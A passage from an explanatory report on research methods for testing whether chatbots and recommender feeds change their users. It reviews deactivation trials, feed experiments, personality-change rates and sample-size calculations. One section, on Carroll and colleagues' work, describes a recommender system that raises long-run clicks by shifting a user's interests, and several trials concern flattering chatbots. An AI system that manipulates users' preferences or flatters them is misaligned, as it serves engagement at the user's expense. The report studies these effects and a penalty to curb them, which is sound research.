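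### Continued use against stopping

All these trials gave people a chatbot. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead pay existing users to stop for a while. Economists have used this design to study Facebook. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for 40 dollars a week. The payment condition excluded anyone who would have wanted more money, and the people who find AI hardest to give up may also be the ones it has affected most.

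Zhao and colleagues had the treatment group give up AI for fourteen days and the control group for one. They did this because control members who carried on as usual might have been disappointed and left, or realised that the researchers were mainly interested in the other group. Both groups agreed to abstain and installed the same software, so neither the agreement nor the software should explain a difference between them.

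The software was a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, including those held on a phone. It couldn't detect the use of other companies' chatbots on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants whether they had used AI. Each person in the treatment group earned an $80 bonus for complying, which gave them a reason not to admit using it. The control group's bonus was $5.71, the same daily rate for a single day.

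Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the treatment group than in the control group during the experiment (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.19, calculated from the p-value). The treatment group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling more supported. In response to an open question at the end, 7.7% mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes.

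Two weeks after the experiment, the treatment group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. The interval for this estimate is about −0.30 to −0.03, so the effect may not have grown. The treatment group also still reported using AI less than the control group did, though the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The lower loneliness could therefore be a lasting benefit of the two-week break or a result of continuing to use AI less.

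By then the treatment group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group (by 0.18 standard deviations each), although neither difference was significant at the end of the fortnight. The competence result is the part of the trial closest to Ruth's case, although feeling competent is not the same as persisting. The researchers could have tested whether persistence recovers by also timing people on a puzzle before, during and after the break.

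### People who don't follow the instructions

Among participants who completed the experiment's final survey, 81.4% of the treatment group and 91.6% of the control group had fully complied. Comparing only those who complied could mislead, because the two groups might then differ in more than the length of their break. Almost anyone can manage a day without AI, but people who manage two weeks may need it less or have more friends to ask.

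Researchers usually solve this by analysing everyone according to the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. This keeps the groups comparable, but it estimates the effect of being told to stop, which is normally smaller than the effect of stopping. If people who broke the rules got no benefit, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.10 / 0.81, or 0.12 standard deviations. Someone who lapsed on the twelfth day probably got most of the benefit, so the true figure is likely between 0.10 and 0.12.

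### When one group is more likely to finish

Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but more people dropped out of the control group. In the treatment group, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the experiment's final survey, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the control group. The bonus is one likely reason, since the treatment group had much more money at stake. As a result, the treatment group's average includes some people who would have dropped out if assigned to the control group.

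Zhao and colleagues dealt with this using statistical methods that assume the available data can account for who left, and got similar results with more than one method. Researchers can also calculate how far the result could move without that assumption, using a trimming bound. The first step is to work out what share of the treated completers are "extra":

share to trim = (0.859 − 0.743) / 0.859 ≈ 0.136

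That is about 36 of the 263 people. Nobody knows which 36, so researchers calculate the effect twice. They first remove the 36 people whose loneliness fell the most, which gives the result least favourable to stopping. Then they put them back and remove the 36 whose loneliness fell the least or rose the most, which gives the most favourable result. The true effect on people who would have finished whichever group they were in lies between the two results, apart from uncertainty due to chance.

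Suppose changes in loneliness are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, in the same units as the effect. Removing the highest or lowest 13.6% then moves the average by about 0.15. If the effect at the end of the experiment was a fall of 0.10, the bounds run from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.05. Without further assumptions, we could not then conclude from the trial that stopping made people less lonely.

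The unfavourable bound requires an unlikely situation, though. The 36 extra people could account for the whole effect only if their loneliness fell by about 0.74 standard deviations more than that of the other treated completers (0.10 / 0.136). People who stay for the money could differ from the others, but it is hard to see why their loneliness would improve that much more. The extra people could therefore explain the result in principle, but it is still more likely than not to reflect a real effect.

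Trimming also assumes that anyone who would have finished in the control group would have finished in the treatment group. A student with an essay due might have accepted one day without ChatGPT but quit the study rather than go without it for fourteen. If many participants were like this, the true effect could lie outside the bounds. The best remedy is to prevent the imbalance, for example by offering both groups the same bonus for completing every survey and keeping the payment for abstaining separate and small.

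### What participants think the researchers want

People who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Comparisons between chatbot styles are the least prone to it, because someone talking to a warm chatbot needn't know that others have a cold one. Deactivation studies are much more prone to it. The one-day control hides the purpose at first, but by the tenth day without AI, a participant can probably guess that the researchers are studying the effects of going without it.

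In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the treatment group reported no significant improvement in mood or general well-being. This counts against a pure demand effect, because people who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have claimed to be happier as well as less lonely. But many people have heard that technology isolates us, so participants may have had stronger expectations about loneliness than about mood.

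Asking participants what they think the study is about helps if researchers do it early. By the end, someone who feels less lonely may guess that the study is about loneliness because of that change, so the guess would be its result rather than its cause. As a stronger test, researchers could tell a random half of each group that people often feel closer to others without AI, and the other half that people often feel more cut off. If the choice of message changed reported loneliness by only 0.02 standard deviations, a demand effect would be unlikely to explain a fall of 0.10, but a change of 0.15 would make that explanation plausible.

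Phone records of calls and messages would also help, since a wish to please the researchers is less likely to affect them than people's own reports of how much they socialised.

### Why stopping need not undo the effects of starting

If giving up AI for two weeks lowers loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, taking up AI could have raised it by much more than that. Suppose a man gradually stopped asking his friends for advice after he got a chatbot, and they stopped calling him. When researchers block the chatbot, he may phone one of them the next day, but two weeks is too short to rebuild friendships that faded over two years.

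The true figure could also be smaller, or zero. People who lose a tool they use every day immediately have to find another way to do things, and asking the nearest person is often the quickest. Someone who had never used a chatbot might have looked up the recipe in a book. A break is also a novelty, and people may put effort into filling the time that they wouldn't keep up for a year.

The two kinds of trial also involve different people. Trials that assign a chatbot are most informative about people who didn't already use one, while deactivation trials are informative about people who chose to use one and kept using it. Zhao and colleagues point out that non-users are becoming scarce, so researchers will increasingly have to rely on deactivation. In their trial, loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, as we would expect if its effects build up. But early adopters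 probably differ from later ones in many ways, and daily time spent with AI made no difference to the result.

A trial that both assigns and withdraws a chatbot would be much more informative about dispositions. Researchers could give a chatbot to half of a group of non-users for a year, then take it away from a random half of those users for three months. Suppose that after the year the users are 0.3 standard deviations less persistent than the control group. If those who lose the chatbot recover within weeks, they had probably just adapted to having fast help. If they are still 0.3 standard deviations behind after three months, and the control group hasn't changed, the chatbot has probably altered their disposition.

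### What the trials measured

None of these trials reports a change in patience, persistence, empathy or reasoning habits. The closest outcomes are self-esteem and general self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to cope. The three-week trial of flattering chatbots measured intellectual humility and found no effect.

| Trial | Duration | Comparison | Main outcomes | Disposition among the reported outcomes? |
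|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other modes and topics of conversation | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, preferred confidant | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmer and colder versions of one model | Appeal, attachment, emotional and social health | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | The same chatbot without personal information | Closeness, use of advice, comfort with asking people | General self-efficacy; no effect of personalisation |
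| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | No chatbot | Loneliness before and after chats | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Loneliness, social health, wish for company | No; personality measured only at the start |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student; a short journal | Loneliness | No |
| Ho and colleagues | 5 days of each activity | Journaling by the same people | Attitudes to AI, well-being | Self-esteem, without a starting measurement |
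| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks, with a follow-up 2 weeks later | One day without AI | Loneliness, social contact, well-being | No |

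## What studies of social media and recommender systems teach

Well before ChatGPT, researchers were studying whether software changes its users, and one of their trials was more than thirty times as large as Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment. Much of this work is about social media feeds, which rely on recommender systems. These systems predict how likely a user is to click on, watch or reply to each available item, show the items that score highest, and use the user's reactions to make the next predictions.

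Recommender systems learn from choices that their own recommendations influence, so it is hard to tell whether they are learning someone's tastes or altering them. If a man watches one chess video in January and forty in June, he may already have liked chess, or he may have come to like it because the system kept showing it to him. His viewing record would look the same either way. Akbulut and colleagues cite research on how recommender systems shape preferences in this way as a reason to study chatbots that adapt to their users.

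### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

One way to measure a feed's effects on people is to have some of them stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 1,700 Americans willing to give up Facebook for four weeks for $102 or less, and paid a random subset to do so before the 2018 midterm elections. Compared with the control group, those who gave it up knew less about the news, held less polarised views on political issues, and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on well-being. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

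Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report a much larger experiment from the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The treatment group earned $150 for staying off the platform for six weeks, and the control group earned $25 for staying off it for just the first week. Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score for these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

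These effects are small. The Facebook result would move the median user to about the 52nd percentile, and is about 22% as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training. They are also effects on recent mood, so they provide little evidence about dispositions.

About a quarter of participants provided usable app logs. In these logs, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes on it, with no clear drop in total phone time. The Instagram trial therefore mostly compared Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, rather than with life offline. The 2018 trial relied on self-reports, which suggested that more of the time went to offline activities.

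A chatbot trial needs the same kind of log. If Ruth gave up ChatGPT but found every answer on an accountants' forum instead, her persistence might not recover, and a researcher who knew only that she had stopped using ChatGPT could wrongly conclude that the damage was permanent.

The sample was large but self-selected. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. Most people never clicked on the invitation, and many who did would not leave for 25 dollars a week. Weighting can correct for known differences, such as party and education, but not for whatever makes someone willing to leave. Allcott and colleagues also point out that the effect could differ if everyone left together, since someone who leaves on their own still has friends who organise their parties on Facebook.

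A staggered roll-out can show what happens when a whole community gets a product. In a 2022 paper, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, and found that it had worsened students' mental health. But Facebook had no news feed in that period, so the result may not apply to its later versions. Findings about chatbots may also fail to apply to later versions, since chatbots change even faster.

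### Changing what people see

People who leave a platform lose its recommendations along with everything else, including messages from friends and the habit of checking. To isolate the effect of recommendations, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change the feed.

In the 2020 election project, Andrew Guess and colleagues recruited more than 20,000 users each from Facebook and Instagram and gave a randomly chosen minority a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for about three months. Compared with users who kept the ordinary feed, they spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In another experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds lowered people's knowledge of the news without reducing polarisation.

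*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users, some of whom were shown about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but it could have missed an effect as large as the one that leaving Facebook has on mood.

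The deactivation trial led to a similar conclusion. Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, found that deactivation had close to zero effect on polarisation, whereas the smaller 2018 trial had found a reduction. Perhaps the two elections differed, or the earlier estimate was partly due to chance.

Meta was also changing the ordinary feed while researchers used it as their comparison. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The experiments therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that carried less untrustworthy news than usual, and the results might have been different a year earlier.

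Researchers can avoid depending on a company by building their own platform. In four experiments, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, showed nearly 9,000 people real YouTube videos on a site that resembled YouTube. They randomly assigned people to politically balanced or slanted recommendations and let them choose what to watch. Random assignment let them separate what the system offers from what the user wants, which researchers cannot do with YouTube's own records. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's views about policy. But the exposure was short, so the experiments are weak evidence about what years of slanted recommendations would do.

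These results are evidence against the idea that feeds quickly and easily change people's politics, but they are weaker evidence against slow change. By 2020, many participants had spent a decade on Facebook, and most had held their party loyalties for longer. If the feed had shaped their views in 2012, three months of a different feed might not have reversed that effect.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

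Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

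Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that this asymmetry was their most striking finding. A likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Nature Asia reports that people who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists, while switching it off hardly affected whom people followed. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts people follow, so posts from activists they found and followed through the algorithm still appear after they turn it off.

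This would also help explain why turning off Facebook's algorithm in 2020 had no measurable effect on attitudes, a contrast Costa draws in *Does X's algorithm push politics right*. For chatbots, it strengthens the concern that a deactivation trial could miss effects that persist after people stop using the chatbot, such as faded friendships.

The asymmetry is less certain than the effect of switching the algorithm on, because one significant result and one insignificant result don't establish a difference. The same problem applies to the trial that compared texting a peer with texting a chatbot.

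The two halves of the experiment also involved different people. Those who started with the chronological feed had chosen or kept it, and they may be easier to influence with unfamiliar posts than people who already used the algorithm. To show directly that the effect persists, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for a random group and later switch it off for a random half of that group.

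### The dispute over screen time

Most research on social media and well-being has used surveys rather than experiments, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions from the same data, partly because every analysis involves choices. Suppose a survey on chatbots and patience has three measures of use, four measures of patience, two reasonable sets of confounders to adjust for, and two rules for excluding careless answers. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2, or 48, possible analyses. Even if use and patience were unrelated, we would expect two or three of these analyses to give statistically significant results.

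In specification-curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed, researchers run all 48 analyses, sort the estimates from lowest to highest, and mark which choices produced each one. If every negative estimate comes from the same measure of patience, the conclusion depends on that measure. Researchers then shuffle the data to break any link between use and patience, rerun all the analyses, and repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces such an extreme set of results.

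Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied the method in 2019 to three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in total. Adolescents who used digital technology more had lower well-being, but this use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. In one comparison, regularly eating potatoes was nearly as negatively associated with well-being.

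Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that this average combined very different things, such as television and social media, or boys and girls. In 2022 they applied the same method to social media alone and reported median associations between about −0.11 and −0.24 for girls. Both sides ran many analyses, so the dispute was largely over which ones to include. A specification curve shows how analytic choices affect the results, but researchers still have to decide which choices are sensible. If heavy use harms people by reducing their time with friends, analyses that adjust for that time will understate the harm, and running more of them won't correct the error.

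A small average effect can hide a larger effect on some users, however one interprets the data on girls. If social media lowered the well-being of 10% of teenagers by 0.5 standard deviations and didn't affect the rest, the average loss would be only 0.05 standard deviations. In 2020, Ine Beyens and colleagues looked for differences between individuals by surveying 63 Dutch adolescents repeatedly for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and the others felt about the same. Each adolescent answered only about 34 prompts, so some of these differences are probably noise.

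In the 2020 deactivation trial, leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, and the estimates for all other groups were less than half as large. This fits the concern about young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.062). On Facebook the benefit was concentrated among people over 35, which few people had predicted. Searching for vulnerable groups after the fact again allows too many possible analyses, so chatbot researchers should say beforehand which groups they expect to be affected.

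Allcott and colleagues also used the trial to check survey methods. When they applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions. Because the errors were not all in the same direction, researchers cannot treat survey results even as an upper or lower limit.

### Comparing people with how they would have changed anyway

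The experiments measure whether a feed changed people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues address why a recommender system would change them and how much of a change to attribute to it.

Suppose a feed has only two topics, and Nina's interest is 30% in politics and 70% in cooking. Each day the system shows her one post, and her interest moves 5 percentage points towards its topic. Political posts are good at provoking clicks, so:

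chance of clicking on a political post = 0.9 × interest in politics

chance of clicking on a recipe = 0.6 × interest in cooking

On the first day, Nina has a 27% chance of clicking on politics and a 42% chance of clicking on a recipe. A system that maximises each day's clicks shows her recipes, and after six days she is interested only in cooking and clicks 60% of the time. A system that maximises clicks over the whole year shows her politics instead. It gets fewer clicks at first, but after fourteen days she is interested only in politics and clicks 90% of the time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because changing Nina's interests is one way for the system to get more clicks over a long period. The system that maximises each day's clicks also changes her interests, but only as a side effect.

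Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate such changes before they release a system. They train a model on records of past users to predict how people's preferences respond to different recommendations, and then simulate the new system. To judge the result, they compare it with a baseline of changes they consider safe, such as how people's preferences would have moved without the system's interference:

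induced shift = preference under the system − preference under the neutral policy, at the same date

Comparing the feeds on the same date matters because people also change for other reasons. Suppose an election campaign would have raised Nina's interest in politics from 30% to 45% on a feed that showed both topics equally. If the far-sighted system takes her to 100%, her interest has risen by 70 points, but the system caused only 55 of them. If the short-sighted system takes her to zero, her interest has fallen by 30 points, but the system lowered it by 45, because it also prevented the 15-point rise that the campaign would have caused.

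Designers can then subtract a penalty for induced shifts from the system's engagement score. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, systems trained this way avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. However, the researchers knew the simulated users' true preferences. With real people, the model has to infer preferences from clicks, and a click on an infuriating headline may not show what someone wants to read.

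A neutral baseline is also hard to define. The table shows how much of Nina's move to 100% politics we would attribute to the system under four baselines. The figures for where she would have ended up under each are invented.

| Neutral policy | Her interest in politics after a year | Shift attributed to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Her interests stay as they were | 30% | 70 points |
| No feed at all | 35% | 65 points |
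| Equal shares of both topics | 45% | 55 points |
| Newest posts from accounts she follows | 60% | 40 points |

None of these baselines is obviously right. Assuming fixed interests would attribute the election's effect on Nina to the system. Equal shares would show her more politics than she would have chosen at the start. The X experiment suggests that an algorithm can influence whom people follow, so a chronological feed may already include part of the algorithm's effect. The effect of having no feed depends on what she would do instead, and most of the people who left Instagram opened another app.

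A large induced shift does not mean that the system did harm. A good cookery teacher would also make Nina more interested in cooking than she would otherwise have been. Comparing her with the baseline shows how much the system influenced her, but not whether that influence was welcome.

Researchers running chatbot trials face the same choice when they pick a control group. Ibrahim and colleagues edited the validation out of their neutral chatbot's replies, but one could reasonably argue that the natural comparison is a kind friend, who offers some validation. The best researchers can do is state their baseline and, if possible, include more than one.

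### Which lessons carry over to chatbots

The null results on feeds offer little reassurance about chatbots. A feed selects existing posts for users who mostly scroll, whereas a chatbot replies to what the user has just said, argues back when she disagrees, and can do her work for her. Most feed experiments also measured political attitudes, which may change when people see different messages. The worry about Ruth is that she will become less persistent because she gets less practice at struggling with a problem, which could happen even if the chatbot never expressed an opinion.

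Exposure is also harder to measure for chatbots than for social media. Thousands of people see the same post, so researchers can classify its source once and count how many like-minded posts each user saw. Chatbot conversations are private and nearly all different, so researchers have no common list of items to classify.

Outside researchers rarely control commercial chatbots, but social media research suggests two ways to run experiments anyway. In the 2020 project, Meta drew the samples and deactivated the accounts, while the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Such partnerships require the company's agreement. The X experiment instead used a feed setting available to every user. Chatbot researchers could similarly pay random groups of users to turn a chatbot's memory on or off for six months.

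Researchers can also alter a commercial product without the company's help. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment in which a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing fewer posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. A similar extension could remove flattery from a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, though it would not work in a phone app.

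Of the methods used to study social media, deactivation transfers most directly to conversational AI. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the idea of a briefly abstaining control group from the Facebook and Instagram trials, but could not match their sample size. If going without AI changed persistence by 0.06 standard deviations, the same amount that leaving Facebook changed mood, a trial with the precision of Zhao and colleagues' loneliness estimate would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

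Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, costs almost nothing by comparison. The plan for the 2020 deactivation trial listed 61 main outcomes, enough for a few to be significant by chance. The Instagram result for mood was significant on its own (p = 0.016), but after the planned correction for the other outcomes, the figure was 0.14, which did not meet the researchers' own standard. A chatbot study that measures patience, empathy and reasoning in several ways will also have many outcomes, and researchers should specify in the plan which one would count as evidence that a disposition had changed.

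## Inferring change over years from shorter studies

Most of the chatbot trials of 2025 and 2026 lasted between five days and four weeks, while Ruth has used her chatbot for two years. A small effect after a few weeks could grow large or could already be disappearing.

### Four paths that start alike

Suppose using a chatbot for three months lowers people's persistence by 0.05 standard deviations. The table shows how far users could fall behind non-users by later dates, depending on how the effect develops after those three months.

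| Path | What happens | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Every quarter takes off another 0.05, and people recover none of it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Levelling off | Every quarter takes off another 0.05, but people recover half of their earlier loss | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Fading | Only the first quarter does any harm, and people recover half of what remains each quarter | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
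| Delayed onset | Nothing happens for nine months, then losses accumulate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A trial that stops after three months can't separate the first three paths and would miss the fourth. Adding a survey at six months hardly helps, because 0.10 and 0.08 are too close to tell apart. To distinguish all four paths, researchers need a measurement before people start and at least three afterwards, one early, one in the middle and one late. Three waves spread over two years are more informative than ten in the first six months.

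Online platforms have the most experience with how effects change over time, because they run thousands of randomised experiments and keep a few of them going for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities have learned. At the music service Pandora, the effects of playing more advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. Google found that the effects of showing more advertisements rose steeply and then stabilised. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

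The experts agreed that effects rarely change direction, though some do. When Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers might likewise make people give up more often in the first month and less often after a year. But these experiments measured product use, which may change faster than people's character. Sigerson and colleagues also note that little systematic evidence is public on how effects change over time, because platforms reserve long experiments for their biggest changes.

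### How fast dispositions usually move

Researchers can judge whether a projected effect is plausible by comparing it with how fast dispositions normally change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panels with 166,971 people in total and tracked the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). From one year of age to the next, the average level of each trait changed by between 0.017 standard deviations (extraversion) and 0.026 (conscientiousness), counting rises and falls alike.

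At those rates, ordinary drift takes four to six years to change a trait by 0.10. If two years with a chatbot lowered a trait by 0.10, the effect would be two to three times the ordinary drift over the same period. An accumulated change of 0.40 would equal 15 or more years of ordinary drift, so a researcher who extends a straight line that far needs good evidence for it.

Individuals' scores change much more than the average does, because some rise while others fall. *Personality Trait Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues, 2021) reports that people's trait scores typically correlate at 0.4 to 0.6 with their scores ten years later. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of individual changes over the decade is as large as that of the scores themselves, though part of this is measurement error. Narrow traits may be easier to shift than broad ones, and persistence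 is closer to a narrow trait. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a large meta-analysis, found that measures of narrow facets were less stable than measures of the broad traits.

Therapy can change personality traits within months. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) pooled 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatment, and found an average change of d = 0.37 over about 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most, and the changes persisted at follow-ups after treatment. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022), most of the change came in the first weeks, and it levelled off after eight to ten weeks.

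The figure of 0.37 may be too high. *Personality Change Through Arts Education* notes that most of the studies did not assign people at random, and that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the improvement. However, the review also found the changes in true experiments.

### A chatbot built to change personality

The benchmark closest to conversational AI is PEACH, a smartphone coach with a simple chatbot. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of PEACH in which 1,523 people each chose a trait they wanted to raise or lower. According to Allemand and colleagues, users then chatted with the coach twice a day for three months and received small tasks, feedback and encouragement.

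People who wanted to raise a trait reported an increase of d = 0.52, and those who wanted to lower one reported a decrease of d = 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (d = 0.35), but the decreases they reported (d = 0.22) could have been due to chance. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

These effects are large, but the evidence for them is weaker at the later measurements. The control group received the coaching after waiting only one month, so there was no uncoached group to compare against at three months or at the follow-up. Olaru and colleagues note that only 36.2% of participants filled in the questionnaire at the end of the programme, and those who did were more conscientious to begin with. The observers could also have been influenced by knowing the participants' goals, since participants recruited them and may well have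 told them.

Olaru and colleagues found that changes were uneven across narrower traits. People who wanted to be more extraverted reported being much more sociable (d = 0.89) but hardly more assertive (d = 0.12). People who wanted to be more conscientious reported being more productive but not more responsible. A chatbot could similarly affect only one part of a disposition, and an average over the whole disposition would understate the change in that part.

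PEACH shows that self-reported traits can change within months, that people close to the user can notice the change, and that simple software can deliver the programme, but it doesn't show that traits drift when people aren't trying to change. *Volitional personality trait change* describes two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted to increase a trait tended to do so, even though one of the two programmes meant to help them had no effect. Wanting to change may therefore account for much of the change.

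Olaru and colleagues found a hint of unintended change. Participants' answers to some questions about traits they were not working on also shifted over time. The researchers suggest that these shifts were side effects of the coaching. That is possible, but three months of reflecting on their own character could also have changed how participants interpreted the questions.

Life events are a better comparison for unintended change, and their effects tend to be small and hard to replicate. Bleidorn and colleagues report fairly consistent changes after a first romantic relationship and after the move from school to college or work, but little evidence that becoming a parent changes the Big Five traits. If parenthood doesn't reliably change these broad traits, it would be surprising if using a chatbot changed them much. Change is more likely in a narrow habit that someone used to practise every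 working day and has stopped practising.

### How many people a study needs

An effect of 0.10 is a sensible target for a long study, since it is small enough to be plausible and large enough to matter across a population. If everyone's persistence fell by 0.10 standard deviations, the share of people below the level that now marks the bottom 5% would rise to about 6.1%. The number of people a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d is:

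people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of crossing it. For a d of 0.10, the required sample is about 1,570 people per group. If researchers also measure the disposition beforehand, they can adjust for differences that already existed between people. With a correlation of 0.70 between the first and last scores, this multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.70², or 0.51, reducing it to about 800. If 30% of participants drop out, researchers have to start with 800 / 0.70, or about 1,145 people per group.

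The correlation of 0.70 is realistic for two years. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, traits in the first and third years correlated at 0.68 on average. Losing only 30% of participants may be optimistic. If a two-year trial lost as large a share of its participants as PEACH did in three months, it would need to start with about 2,200 people per group, and those who stayed might no longer be typical.

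Researchers designed several recent trials to detect much larger effects. Zhao and colleagues sized their sample to detect a d of at least 0.3 in their deactivation trial, and Akbulut and colleagues treated 0.30 as the smallest effect of interest in their five-day trial. The table shows the formula's results for six trials, assuming groups of roughly equal size.

| Trial | Length | People per group | Smallest d with an 80% chance of detection | The same, with a baseline score correlated at 0.70 |
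|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 331 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Li and colleagues (texting a peer) | 2 weeks | 99 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 250 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 78 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 341 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fang and colleagues (voice and text) | 4 weeks | 327 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Actual precision varies with the outcome. Zhao and colleagues could have detected an effect of about 0.13 on loneliness. Kirk and colleagues, with 2,028 people, could have detected an effect of about 0.07 on emotional health, so the necessary precision is achievable, at least over four weeks.

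A trial with just enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 has only about a 15% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. Any significant estimate would have to be above 0.21, more than twice the true effect. A literature of such trials would contain many null results and a few exaggerated ones, and someone who read only the exaggerated results would expect far too much change over the years.

### Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term ones

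Economists can estimate a treatment's long-run effect without waiting for the later outcome. They use older data to work out how early measurements predict that outcome, then apply the prediction, called a surrogate index, to a new trial that has only the early measurements. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. The treated and untreated groups in the new trial must be comparable, as random assignment ensures. Once the early measurements are known, knowing who was treated must not improve the prediction of the later outcome. And the early measurements must predict the later outcome in the same way in the old data and the new trial.

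The second assumption is the hardest to defend for chatbots. Suppose that in an older panel, people who were one standard deviation more satisfied with their working day in March were 0.2 standard deviations more persistent two years later. A new trial finds that a chatbot raises satisfaction by 0.5 standard deviations within three months. The index predicts persistence will rise by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10 standard deviations. But if the chatbot raises satisfaction by sparing people hard work, two years without hard work could lower their persistence by 0.10 instead.

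Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that raises short-term engagement with a product but lowers long-term retention. It also shows that the index can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early measurements, if something else influences both those measurements and the later outcome. For example, conscientious people in the older panel may have been both more satisfied and more persistent, without their satisfaction causing their persistence.

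The method has worked well in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months, once researchers had more than a month of data. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used 14 days of Netflix data to predict effects at 63 days. Their conclusions matched those based on the measured 63-day effects about 95% of the time. However, the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that turned out to be clearly beneficial.

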